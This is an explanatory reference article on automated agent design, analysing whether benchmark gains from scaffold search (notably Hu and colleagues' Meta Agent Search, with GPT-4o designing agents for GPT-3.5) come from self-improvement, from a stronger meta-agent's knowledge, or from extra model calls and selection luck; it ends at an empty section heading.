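# Stronger meta-agent models as the source of gains in automated agent design

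## The model that edits and the model that is scored

In automated agent design, a language model writes or revises the software around a language model to improve the whole system's performance on a set of tasks. A language model only produces text in reply to text. To repair a program or search the web, it needs software that passes it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The model and software together are an agent. Engineers have written most of this software by hand. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), Hu, Lu and Clune proposed having a model write it instead. Researchers have since reported large gains on benchmarks (standard sets of automatically scored tasks) without changing the model under test.

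In many of these experiments, the model that edits the agent is much stronger than the model that is scored, so the gain has two possible explanations. An AI system may have found a way to improve itself, or a stronger model may have put some of its knowledge into a form that a weaker model can use.

### The scaffold

A language model's weights are the numbers set during training, which stay fixed while the model is in use. Its scaffold, which many recent papers call a "harness", is everything else that makes it an agent: the prompts, code, tools and control flow (the rules for what happens after each reply). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, and divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

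*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) began with a scaffold of only 49 lines of Python. The scaffold had a system prompt of a few sentences, one tool for running shell commands, and a loop that called the model, executed the commands in its reply, added the output to the conversation, and stopped once a reply contained no command. It had no code to stop hung commands or shorten overlong conversations. After five rounds of rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the scaffold had 430 lines, including code to truncate long outputs, code to compress old history, and an independent review of the work.

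Such code changes the score because a model's reply depends on the text it is given as well as on its weights, and the scaffold determines that text. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case from HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one document. One question depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold ran one search, then had the model restate the question as the query for a second. In 128 attempts it never retrieved the abstract on George Litto, the producer, and the model reported that the documents did not mention a producer. An improved scaffold built the second query around the name found in the first search. It retrieved the abstract in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122. Both scaffolds used Qwen3-8B with the same weights.

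On LawBench, where the model must name the criminal charges that fit a case, Kim and colleagues found that a new scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt score by about 25 percentage points. About 21 of those points came from cases that the model had already solved at least once in 64 attempts with the old scaffold and still solved with the new one. The researchers call this kind of gain elicitation (more frequent success on tasks already within reach) and contrast it with expansion, which brings new tasks within reach. A new scaffold can therefore raise a score a great deal while adding few tasks that the model can solve.

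### How a design search runs

A design search uses two models, or one model in two roles. The meta-agent writes or edits the scaffold. The target runs inside the scaffold, and researchers report its task score. Papers also call the meta-agent the proposer, optimizer, builder or evolver, and the target the solver or task agent.

The search starts from a seed scaffold, often a deliberately plain one. The meta-agent reads the seed and proposes a changed version. The search program runs the target inside that version on validation tasks, scores the results, and stores the code and the score in an archive. The meta-agent reads the archive before each new proposal, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The experimenters then score the best design, or a few of the best, on held-out tasks.

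In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) aim to find the scaffold H that maximizes the expected score of a fixed model M over a distribution of tasks. Their meta-agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. Their archive is an ordinary folder that holds the code, scores and full run records of every earlier candidate, and the meta-agent searches it with standard command-line tools. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. The meta-agent never sees results from the test set.

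In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), by Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, the meta-agent gets full run records from a development set, only an average score from a validation set, and nothing from the test set. A separate server runs the test set after the meta-agent has nominated its final scaffold. Full records help with diagnosis, but they also let the meta-agent write a scaffold that fits only the development tasks.

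### The three pairings

The same model can fill both roles. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5 each revised the scaffold it ran in.

More commonly, the meta-agent is the stronger model. In Hu and colleagues' Meta Agent Search algorithm, GPT-4 designs agents that run on the older, cheaper GPT-3.5. Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write scaffolds for models including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

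The meta-agent is rarely weaker than the model being scored. *Turbo Harness* (2026) comes close to this arrangement. It uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to adapt the scaffold to each task, and any model can then do the task. But the small model starts from a scaffold that a full search has already optimized, draws on the records of that search, and has been trained for this one job with reinforcement learning.

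The most obvious reason to pair a strong meta-agent with a cheap target is cost. The meta-agent writes each candidate once, while the target must run it on every validation task, often several times. Hu and colleagues scored their designs on GPT-3.5 to save compute, and queries to that cheaper model still made up most of the bill. A cheap target also saves money after the search, when a firm no longer pays for the meta-agent but still pays for the target on every query. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a company's budget requests. With the large model Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reached 97.3% accuracy at $0.22 a query. The small model Gemma 4 26B reached only 75.0% in the same scaffold, but 98.3% in a scaffold that a meta-agent had adapted to it, at about 8% of the large model's cost.

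The target model's starting performance also matters, because a search has less room to improve a target that already does well. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) includes a search on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with the fairly strong DeepSeek-V4-Flash as target. The starting scaffold solved 70.8% of the tasks. The best of ten candidates matched that score, and the other nine scored between 64.0% and 69.7%. The main experiments therefore used weaker targets. This result illustrates why researchers choose targets with room to improve, but ten candidates on one benchmark are too few to establish that strong models gain nothing from a search.

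Sometimes the target model cannot do the editing. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that a capable coding agent can repair its own scaffold, but that a small or specialized target needs an external optimizer.

These are sound engineering reasons, but they have nothing to do with finding out whether AI systems can improve themselves. Xu is not surprised that a strong model can build a good scaffold for a weaker one, and is more interested in whether a leading model can improve its own scaffold beyond what human engineers have built.

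### Self-improvement in two senses

In the loose sense, "self-improvement" covers any gain a system makes without a person writing the changes. In the narrow sense, the system produced by one round of changes must carry out the next. Every search described above is self-improvement in the loose sense.

Ren and colleagues give a formal definition of what they call scaffolding improvement. In slightly simplified notation:

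Σ(t+1) = U( Σ(1), …, Σ(t); E(t) ), with θ(t+1) = θ(t)

Here Σ(t) is the scaffold after round t, and the second equation keeps the weights fixed. E(t) is the output of a procedure that the agent carries out on some set of tasks, using its current weights and scaffold. Their examples are proposed prompt edits, reorganized memory, changes to tools and new control routines. U is the mechanism that commits this output to the scaffold. They require the change to persist after the task ends, which rules out notes that an agent discards when it finishes.

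Under a strict reading of the definition, the agent being improved must produce the edits. A search in which GPT-4 writes agents for GPT-3.5 doesn't qualify, because GPT-3.5 is only tested. One could count both models as a single agent and so include the search, but the narrow sense would still exclude it because GPT-4, the part that makes the improvements, would not change. Hu and colleagues list improving the meta-agent itself as future work.

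Even when one model fills both roles, it may edit its scaffold for solving tasks while working from a second, human-written scaffold for editing. Xu objects that such an editor never benefits from its own improvements, and so runs both roles on the same version of the same scaffold. A change the model makes in round three then affects how it edits in round four. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, an earlier system that recursively improves a scaffolding program, is also meant to achieve self-improvement in this narrow sense.

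*VERSE* (2026) makes the same distinction between optimizers that keep their own scaffold fixed and optimizers that rewrite it. When its developers let the optimizer from *Meta-Harness* edit its own scaffold, the optimizer filled it with untested lessons, and no later round beat the starting design on validation. Self-editing helped only after the optimizer could test a draft edit on a training task before submitting it. Meeting the narrow definition therefore does not guarantee a larger gain.

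### Distillation

In classical distillation, a large model, the teacher, produces outputs for many inputs, either finished answers or the probability it assigns to each possible answer. A smaller model, the student, is then trained to match those outputs closely. When the outputs are probabilities, training usually minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. The student stores what it learns in its weights, so it doesn't need the teacher after training.

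Unlike distillation, scaffold search does not train the target model. A stronger meta-agent can pass ability to the target only through the scaffold's text and code, and the target loses that ability when the scaffold is removed. Calling this distillation stretches the term, but the comparison is useful as long as readers remember the difference.

### Splitting the gain

A little notation makes the question measurable. Let F(m, t) be the held-out score of target t in the scaffold that meta-agent m made for it, and let F0(t) be the score of the same target in the seed scaffold. The total gain then splits in two:

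F(m, t) − F0(t) = [ F(t, t) − F0(t) ] + [ F(m, t) − F(t, t) ]

The first bracket, the same-model part, is the gain the target model gets from editing its own scaffold. The second, the helper part, is the further gain from having a different and usually stronger model do the editing.

In a hypothetical example, a target model scores 40 with the seed scaffold, 46 after a search in which it makes its own edits, and 58 after a search in which a strong meta-agent makes them. Of the 18-point gain, the target's own editing accounts for 6 points and the switch to the meta-agent adds 12. A paper that included only the second search could report the total but not this split. Either part can also be negative, since a model can make its own scaffold worse and an outside editor can do less well than the target itself.

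The split was devised for this reference and is not an established measure. Ursekar and colleagues use a similar measure. They fix the target, vary the meta-agent, and report the gain over the seed as a share of the distance to a perfect score. In the invented example, that share would be (58 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 0.30. Their measure gives the total gain but does not divide it. They also point out that most published results mix the effects of the optimizer model, its coding tools, the target and the test protocol. The split has the same problem and means little unless both searches share a seed, a budget and a set of tasks. F(t, t) also covers both a target that edits from a fixed scaffold and one that edits from the scaffold it has just improved, so a large same-model part is not yet proof of self-improvement in the narrow sense.

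The same-model part of the gain still draws on what the target learned in pretraining, its initial training on a vast body of text. Xu cut the editing model off from the internet apart from a few sites such as package registries, leaving it with the run records and its own knowledge, which may well include other people's writing about agents, retry loops and context limits. The 6 points in the example are therefore the target's own only in that no other model supplied them during the search.

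Both parts also include luck. As another hypothetical example, suppose the target has a 50% chance of solving each task in every one of ten scaffolds. If each scaffold is run once on 100 tasks, it will score 50, give or take about 5, and the best of the ten will score about 58 on average. A search that reports the best score will show a gain of 8 points even though all the scaffolds are equally good. Fresh held-out tasks remove that bias only if they aren't used to choose the scaffold. In *Self-Harness*, the meta-agent never sees run records from the held-out tasks, but the search uses their scores to decide which edits to accept. An edit must raise the score on the held-in or held-out set and lower it on neither. The held-out gains in that study, though positive in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, therefore include some luck from selection.

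Even with a clean test set, an apparent gain may come from noise in a single measurement or from one unusually successful search. On 100 tasks, the difference between two independent scores of 40 and 46 has a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than the 6-point gain. Repeating both the scoring and the search addresses these problems. Xu ran the entire search with GPT-5.6 Sol three times and got average held-out scores of 60.71, 60.99 and 60.23, each more than 4.5 points above the seed. Ursekar and colleagues score each nominated scaffold three times per test case and treat differences below a measured noise band as unresolved.

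## Meta Agent Search, in which GPT-4 designs agents for GPT-3.5

In 2024, Hu and colleagues introduced Meta Agent Search, an algorithm that raised the scores of a weak model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by as much as 14 points over the best hand-designed agents. They published their prompts, the code of several discovered agents and confidence intervals for the scores, so readers can trace much of the gain to its source. They call the meta-agent GPT-4, but the exact model was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so the scores below reflect what models could do at the time.

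### The search, step by step

Hu and colleagues give GPT-4o a framework of fewer than 100 lines of Python, which handles routine tasks such as sending a prompt to a model and parsing the reply. GPT-4o writes a single function that receives a question and returns an answer. The function can call GPT-3.5 any number of times, with any prompts, and can use any loops and branches.

1. GPT-4o reads the archive. At the start, the archive holds agents that researchers had already invented, each with its score.
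2. GPT-4o replies with its reasoning, a name for a new agent, and the agent's code.
3. GPT-4o reviews its own proposal twice. In the first review it judges whether the agent differs enough from those in the archive, looks for errors and suggests improvements. In the second it checks the code against a list of common mistakes that Hu and colleagues compiled.
4. The search program runs the new agent on validation questions, with GPT-3.5 answering every call. If the code crashes, GPT-4o receives the error message and repairs the code, up to five times.
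5. The program adds the agent and its validation score to the archive, and the next round begins.

In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) this loop goes by the name sample-evaluate-iterate, and several later systems use it.

The search starts from a set of seed agents. In chain-of-thought, the model reasons step by step before it answers. Self-consistency collects five such answers and combines them by majority vote or with one more model call. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes its answer and revises it, up to five times. In LLM Debate, several copies of the model with different roles argue for two rounds. Quality-Diversity asks for varied answers and then combines them. In step-back abstraction, the model first states the relevant principles, and in role assignment, it chooses an expert role to play.

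The search ran for 25 rounds on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out from a few examples how one grid of colored cells turns into another. Hu and colleagues used only small grids, at most five cells by five, and had the agents write a program that performs the transformation. They set aside 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for the final test, and ran each agent five times on both sets. They also ran a separate 30-round search on each of four other benchmarks. One search with its evaluation cost about $500 on ARC and about $300 on each of the others.

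### Where GPT-4o's knowledge enters

In the main prompt, Hu and colleagues describe GPT-4o as an expert machine-learning researcher who is "deeply familiar with prompting techniques and the agent works from the literature". They then ask it to take inspiration from papers on agents and from academic work in other fields. GPT-4o has no search tool in this setup, so its information about those papers comes from its training or from the archive. People wrote the archive's first entries.

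The prompt also contains more practical human guidance, including the framework code, an example of a well-formed reply, the list of coding mistakes, and a description of the benchmark with a sample question. Hu and colleagues report that the list of mistakes improved the generated code.

GPT-4o receives each agent's overall score, but no record of what GPT-3.5 wrote on any question. Hu and colleagues suggest letting the meta-agent read such records in future work, and later systems such as *Meta-Harness* do so. In 30 rounds of Meta Agent Search, GPT-4o receives only 30 scores and some error messages, from which it could hardly learn how GPT-3.5 goes wrong on a given type of question. Most of what the designs contain probably came from GPT-4o's weights or the seed agents. A later test in *Weak-for-Strong* (2025) fits this explanation. On a math benchmark, the full search did no better than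 30 proposals that the meta-agent made independently, without learning from earlier scores.

### A discovered agent and its ancestors

The best agent the search found for ARC is called Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent. It has GPT-3.5 write five candidate programs, each after step-by-step reasoning, then runs them on the puzzle's worked examples and drops any that solve none. For each remaining program, GPT-3.5 writes "human-like" feedback about common mistakes, followed by comments as an efficiency expert, a readability expert and a simplicity expert. GPT-3.5 then revises each program three times using this feedback. The agent ranks the results by how many worked examples they solve and passes the top three to one last model call, which writes the final program.

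Nearly every part of the agent has a published precedent. Drawing several chains of reasoning and merging them is self-consistency. The cycle of criticism and revision is Self-Refine, and the expert roles resemble those in LLM Debate. All three were in the archive when the search began. Having a model write programs for ARC was already common, and Hu and colleagues supplied the function that tests a program on the worked examples. GPT-4o gradually combined these parts and chose the experts. An agent that drew several answers, refined them and merged the best appeared in round 3, and ideas for more varied feedback, expert evaluation and human-like comments followed in rounds 5, 11 and 12.

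Another discovered agent, the Multi-Step Peer Review Agent, came from the search on science questions. In it, four "experts" answer, criticize one another and revise. Its instruction for revising an answer is identical to the one in the Self-Refine seed, and its instruction to the critics differs from the seed's by a few words. GPT-4o could have copied both from the archive without recalling any papers.

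The ARC agent's code also has a flaw that matters for explaining why the agent works. Before each revision, the code splits all the collected feedback into words, puts them into a Python set to remove repeats, and joins them again. Because a set does not preserve order, GPT-3.5 receives the test results and the experts' advice as a jumble of distinct words. GPT-4o wrote in a code comment that this step was meant to avoid redundancy, and it missed the problem in both of its reviews. A revised program also replaces the earlier one if it solves at least one worked example, even if the earlier one solved more.

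The emptysqua.re post *Review Automated Design of Agentic Systems* doubts the experts for a different reason. ARC scores only whether the output grid is right, so efficiency and readability should not matter, although a simpler program might generalize better from the examples. The post asks for an ablation, a test that removes the experts one at a time to see whether the score falls. Hu and colleagues did not run one. Given the scrambled feedback, the gain more likely comes from the five separate attempts, the check against worked examples and the final choice among three programs.

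### The scores

The table compares the discovered agents with the best hand-designed agent on each benchmark, all running on GPT-3.5. The last column comes from searches that began with an empty archive. Reading scores are F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 100, and the other scores are percent correct. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that Hu and colleagues computed by resampling the test results.

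| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Meta Agent Search | Search from an empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 73.9 ± 0.9 |
| Math (MGSM) | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 67.5 ± 3.3 |
| Multi-task (MMLU) | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 68.5 ± 3.3 |
| Science (GPQA) | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 32.7 ± 3.2 |
| ARC | 8.0 ± 3.2 | 13.7 ± 3.9 | no run |

The gains on reading and math are far larger than the confidence intervals. On the other three benchmarks the intervals overlap. On ARC, the difference is about 41 correct answers in 300 attempts compared with 24. Some of it is probably luck, because Hu and colleagues picked their top ARC agents by test accuracy. ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, was very hard for the models of 2024, and later models score far higher on it.

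Prompt wording alone accounts for only part of the improvement. Hu and colleagues also tried OPRO, which rewrites prompts and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. It scored 69.1 on reading but only 30.6 on math, below LLM Debate. The large math gain needed changes to the control flow.

Some searches started from an empty archive, so GPT-4o had no seed agents to copy. Its designs still scored above every hand-designed agent on all four benchmarks, though the margins on multi-task and science questions were within the noise. GPT-4o evidently knew enough about agents to supply workable methods itself. On math, the search from an empty archive beat the seeded search by 14 points. Hu and colleagues suspect that the seeds narrowed GPT-4o's exploration. But they report only one search for each condition, and their intervals cover chance variation in the test answers but not between searches,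 so the 14-point gap could be due to chance.

The size of the math gain also depends on a surprisingly low starting point. Plain chain-of-thought scored 28.0 on MGSM and 65.4 on MMLU in this framework. *Model Comparison*, a page on the benchmark website LLM Stats, lists GPT-3.5 Turbo at 56.3% on MGSM and 69.8% on MMLU, about what the discovered agents reached. Such scores are only loosely comparable because prompts, model versions and question samples differ, and a third-party table is weak evidence. Still, the 28-point gap on MGSM suggests that something in the original setup lowered GPT-3.5's score. One possible cause is the framework's requirement that every reply be in JSON, a strict data format. If so, part of the search's gain came from recovering ability that GPT-3.5 already had.

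### What GPT-4o passed on

In Meta Agent Search, GPT-4o has the same weights and instructions in the last round as in the first, though its archive is longer. The method therefore isn't self-improvement in the narrow sense, and distillation seems a better description. In *RSIFlow* (2026), by contrast, the meta-agent changes between rounds.

GPT-4o's designs do not seem to help GPT-3.5 mainly by supplying facts. If they did, the gains should be largest where GPT-3.5 knows least and GPT-4o knows more. In OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public set of benchmark scores, the version of GPT-4o that designed the agents answered 87.2% of MMLU questions and 49.9% of GPQA questions correctly. The best hand-designed agents using GPT-3.5 scored 65.9% and 31.6%, and guessing would score 25% on GPQA, which has four options per question. OpenAI used different prompts, but the gaps are wide enough to show that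 GPT-4o knew many answers that GPT-3.5 did not. Yet its designs added only 3.7 points on MMLU and 3.0 on GPQA.

GPT-4o finishes the scaffold before the test begins, and the same few dozen lines of code then serve every question, so GPT-4o can't supply the facts a particular question requires. One MMLU question asks for the W-shaped constellation in the northern sky. A model that has never learned the name Cassiopeia won't find it by debating with copies of itself, as the emptysqua.re review also notes. Hu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge for science and multi-task questions but has what it needs for reading and math, where a better procedure can catch its mistakes.

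The designs also worked on benchmarks other than the one GPT-4o wrote them for. Hu and colleagues tested the three best agents from the MGSM search on other benchmarks, still with GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, another set of grade-school math problems, the best of them scored 69.5 ± 3.2, against 43.6 ± 3.4 for the best hand-designed agent. On the reading benchmark, one of these math agents scored 71.9, which was 6 points above the best hand-designed agent but below the 79.4 of the agent the search had built for reading. On GPQA, none of the three beat Self-Refine. General habits such as checking and revising an answer would transfer in this way, unlike facts or tricks specific to one benchmark.

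The transfer of ARC agents to other models is even harder to describe as distillation. Hu and colleagues ran the three agents that did best with GPT-3.5, unchanged, on three other models.

| Model running the agent | Best hand-designed agent on ARC | Best of the three discovered agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.0 ± 3.2 | 13.7 ± 3.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.3 ± 2.8 | 9.7 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.0 ± 5.2 | 37.0 ± 5.3 |
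| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.3 ± 5.5 | 48.3 ± 5.7 |

The GPT-4o in this table is the same version that wrote the designs. Its score rose by 14 points, more than any other model's, without help from a stronger model. The designs could not have given GPT-4o knowledge it lacked, because it wrote them. Instead, they made it carry out procedures that it doesn't follow when simply asked a question. Some of these, such as running a program on the worked examples, are impossible within a single reply. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, then, the designs seem to supply procedures.

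The discovered agents also fit some models better than others. Of the three agents, the one that scored highest with GPT-3.5 scored lowest with each of the other models, and the one that came third with GPT-3.5 scored highest with all of them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the three were no better than Self-Refine. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 judges and corrects its own answers poorly and so needs elaborate feedback, while stronger models do better with simple feedback and more rounds of revision. But the three agents scored within one point of each other with GPT-3.5, so their order could be due to chance.

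### How much extra model calls explain

A discovered agent may score higher simply because it calls GPT-3.5 more often. Self-consistency, the best hand-designed agent on ARC, makes five or six calls per question. The discovered ARC agent makes five calls to draft answers and one to produce the final answer. It also makes seven calls for each draft that solves at least one worked example: one for human-like feedback, three for the experts and three for revisions. If all five drafts qualify, the total is 41 calls. The Multi-Step Peer Review Agent always makes 21. Hu and colleagues optimized for performance alone and did not give the hand-designed agents the same number of calls.

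Comparisons between methods can depend heavily on budget. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared several of the same published methods under equal limits of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per question. On GPT-3.5, plain self-consistency beat both multi-agent debate and Reflexion, a relative of Self-Refine, on four of five datasets and matched them on the fifth. Debate suffered because each round made the answers more alike, so the group could settle on a wrong one. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which tested small models, Self-Refine and Reflexion also lost to repeated sampling when given the same number of tokens. Since GPT-4o built its designs largely out of debate and self-criticism, these results give reason to doubt that the elaborate structure produced the whole gain.

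On ARC, extra attempts are especially valuable because the agent can test them against the worked examples. If GPT-3.5 solves a hypothetical puzzle 8% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. With 20 attempts it is about 81%. An agent that could always recognize a correct program would solve the puzzle at those rates. A program can solve the worked examples and still fail on the test grid, but testing on them makes it much easier to find the one good attempt among several bad ones.

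Voting without a check helps much less, so extra calls are a poorer explanation for the gains on reading and math. In the framework of Hu and colleagues, going from one chain of reasoning to a vote over five raised the math score from 28.0 to 28.2 and the reading score from 64.2 to 64.4. Wang and colleagues explain why with a simple model, in which a majority vote over many attempts almost always succeeds if GPT-3.5's chance of answering the question correctly is above one half and almost always fails if it is below. More votes therefore gain some questions and lose others. Raising the math score from 28 to 53 requires calls that do something different from the first, as LLM Debate's score of 39.0 already suggests.

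Wang and colleagues also found a case in which structure justified the extra compute. Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several partial solutions and prunes the weak ones, did worse than self-consistency on the number puzzle Game of 24 when run with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4 it did much better than self-consistency, even after they accounted for the compute it used. Similarly, in the ARC transfer, the searched designs raised GPT-4o's score by more points than GPT-3.5's. Testing whether structure justifies its compute in Meta Agent Search would require giving self-consistency the same number of calls as each discovered agent and, on ARC, the same check on worked examples.

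### The missing search with a weaker meta-agent

Hu and colleagues never reran the search with a weaker meta-agent. In every search, GPT-4o designed the agents and GPT-3.5 answered the questions. The ten appendices cover transfer between benchmarks, the prompts, the seeds, the empty archive and the costs, but not this experiment. In the earlier notation, the paper reports scores for the seeds and F(m, t), where m is GPT-4o and t is GPT-3.5. It does not report F(t, t), the score GPT-3.5 would reach in a scaffold it designed itself, so its results don't show how much of the 14.4-point gain on math depended on having GPT-4o as the designer.

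The published evidence doesn't show how the missing search, with GPT-3.5 as the meta agent, would have turned out. GPT-3.5 might have done nearly as well as GPT-4o, since the archive already contained the main techniques and GPT-4o reused some of their prompts almost verbatim. It might also have failed to write code that runs, or proposed the same agent again and again. The results from an empty archive don't settle this, because the model working from memory there was GPT-4o. The ARC transfer results also don't show how well GPT-4o would do at designing agents for itself, because the scores that guided its search came from GPT-3.5.

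The paper supports the claim that a strong model can write scaffolds that help a weak one. It doesn't show whether the meta-agent had to be strong, or how quickly the gain would shrink with a weaker one. Cost was hardly an obstacle to testing this. GPT-3.5's answers already made up most of the bill, so a search with GPT-3.5 in both roles would probably have cost no more than the $300 that Hu and colleagues spent on each question-answering benchmark.

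## What the search loop adds to what the meta-agent already knew

A design search can find a better agent in two ways. The meta-agent may use the scores of earlier proposals to improve later ones. Or it may draw every proposal only from its prior knowledge. The search still raises the score in the second case because the program keeps the best of many proposals, but the gain comes from sampling that knowledge repeatedly.

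A chart of the best score so far can't show whether the meta-agent is learning from its earlier designs, because the line never falls and tends to rise with more attempts even if the meta-agent learns nothing. Suppose an unchanging meta-agent's proposals score 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of five will average about 46, and the best of 30 about 50. Hu and colleagues traced the parts of their best ARC agent to ideas from earlier rounds, so GPT-4o evidently reused its earlier designs, but it might have done as well without them. The direct test is to run the same search with the earlier designs hidden from the meta-agent.

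### The same search without its memory

Three Stanford researchers ran that test in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (October 2025). They kept the loop and the models of Meta Agent Search, with GPT-4o as meta-agent and GPT-3.5 as target, and gave each search 30 rounds and seven hand-designed seed agents. They varied only the part of the archive that GPT-4o read before its next proposal:

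- In the cumulative condition it read every earlier design and score, as in the original algorithm.
- In the parallel condition it read only the seven seeds and their scores, so no proposal could build on another.
- In the evolutionary condition it read the seven best-scoring designs found so far.

The program scored candidates on 128 training questions per benchmark, except for GPQA, where it used 32 questions asked five times each. The researchers then tested the winner on 200 new questions, or 160 for GPQA. The table gives those test scores, averaged over three complete searches.

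| Benchmark | Best seed agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Math (MGSM) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Multi-task (MMLU) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Hiding the earlier designs from GPT-4o raised the average gain over the seeds from 3.2 points to 6.9. Most of the increase comes from math. On the other benchmarks the two conditions are within two points of each other, and each condition had only three searches, so the safer conclusion is that reading the whole archive did not help.

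The search loop may have hurt performance on math. The 15 best designs from each search averaged 22.4 on the training questions when GPT-4o read the whole archive and 39.8 when it read only the seed designs. One possible reason is that the Meta Agent Search prompt asks for designs that differ from those in the archive, which pushes GPT-4o further from methods that work as the archive grows.

The Stanford researchers conclude that the evolutionary condition enables learning. On the training questions, its 15 best designs averaged 53.1, against 51.2 in the parallel condition. But on fresh questions, the evolutionary winners averaged 0.7 points less than the parallel ones. With GPT-4o as meta-agent, then, there is little sign that scores from earlier rounds led to better agents. Similarly, *Weak-for-Strong* reports that 30 independent proposals matched the full search on math.

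The researchers also compared which questions the agents solved, using the cosine similarity between their scores on the training questions. The similarity is 1 when two agents solve exactly the same questions. The agents' solved questions overlapped heavily, most of all in the evolutionary condition, where new designs descend from the same few parents. The overlap matters because agents that solve different questions could work together, with each question going to the agent best suited to it.

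For 94% to 96% of the questions, at least one of the 90 agents from each condition's three searches answered correctly. This seems to leave plenty of room for such a division of labor, but on MMLU and GPQA the figure is weak evidence, because 90 agents guessing at random on a four-option question would almost certainly include one right answer.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested an even simpler alternative, random sampling. They asked a model for a scaffold many times, scored each one and kept the best. They compared it with Meta Agent Search and with ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary program search, on questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with GPT-4.1-nano as the target model. Random sampling got 50 scaffold evaluations, ShinkaEvolve about 60 and Meta Agent Search up to 90.

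When Gideoni and colleagues scored the chosen scaffolds ten times each, they found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and random sampling. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat a run of the randomly sampled one 49% of the time. In the main comparison, every search did worse than a plain majority vote over several answers from the target.

Seeing earlier attempts did seem to help on other kinds of problem. Of ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions, random sampling matched or beat AIDE, a specialized system, in only two. A variant that showed the model a few randomly chosen earlier working programs of its own did so in six. A competition entry is a long program that benefits from revision, whereas GPT-4o can write a short question-answering scaffold in one attempt.

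### Luck in the best score

The ARC search shows how far selection luck can inflate a reported score. Its best agent reached 13.7%, 5.7 points above the best hand-designed agent's 8.0%. Hu and colleagues scored all 25 discovered agents on 300 test answers each and used the same scores to pick the three agents they ran on other models.

Suppose the search had found nothing, and all 25 designs had a true accuracy of 8%. The standard error of one design's score would be

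√(0.08 × 0.92 / 300) ≈ 0.0157, or about 1.6 points.

The highest of 25 independent scores lies on average about 1.97 standard errors above the mean. The best design would therefore score roughly 11%, about 3 points above its true score, and those 3 points are more than half the reported lead. But luck would rarely produce the whole lead, since the chance that any of 25 such designs reaches 13.7% is only around 1%. The hand-designed score of 8.0% is the best of five, so it also includes some luck.

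This calculation assumes that the 25 scores are independent and that the 300 answers behind each score are too. The second assumption is doubtful because each agent answered the same 60 puzzles five times. If all the designs reliably solve the same few puzzles, their scores hardly vary and there is almost no luck to correct for. But if each design always solves a different set of puzzles and always fails the rest, its 300 answers give only as much information as 60 independent ones. The standard error would then rise to 3.5 points, and the best of 25 designs would appear nearly 7 points better by luck alone.

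The runs on other models are a partly fresh test of the designs, because luck in GPT-3.5's answers can't carry over to GPT-4o's. With GPT-4o, all three agents beat the best hand-designed agent by at least 7 points. The designs were therefore probably better than the hand-designed ones, though the 5.7-point lead is a poor estimate of how much better.

There is also a general limit on this kind of luck. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, prove that if a search measures K candidates with random error of size s (a standard deviation, for normal errors), the winner's score exceeds its true value on average by at most

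s × √(2 ln K).

The limit is 4.0 points for the ARC example. It is proportional to the error but grows very slowly with the number of candidates, so scoring each candidate more carefully matters more than testing fewer.

Small validation sets make the problem worse. In the Stanford experiment, the winners on MMLU scored 8.5 to 10.8 points lower on fresh questions than on the training questions. Picking the top scorer from 30 equally good candidates on 128 questions would produce a drop of about 8 points by luck alone. In the AIME experiment, every search lost more than 10 points between the validation questions from 2024 and the test questions from 2025. The majority vote lost only about 5 points, and that drop probably came from the 2025 questions being harder.

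Gideoni and colleagues recommend scoring every candidate with a few repetitions, then rescoring the top fifth with more. This costs about half as much as scoring every candidate carefully. With this scoring, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. In this experiment, more reliable scoring helped more than a more elaborate search loop.

### Thirteen rounds on one scaffold

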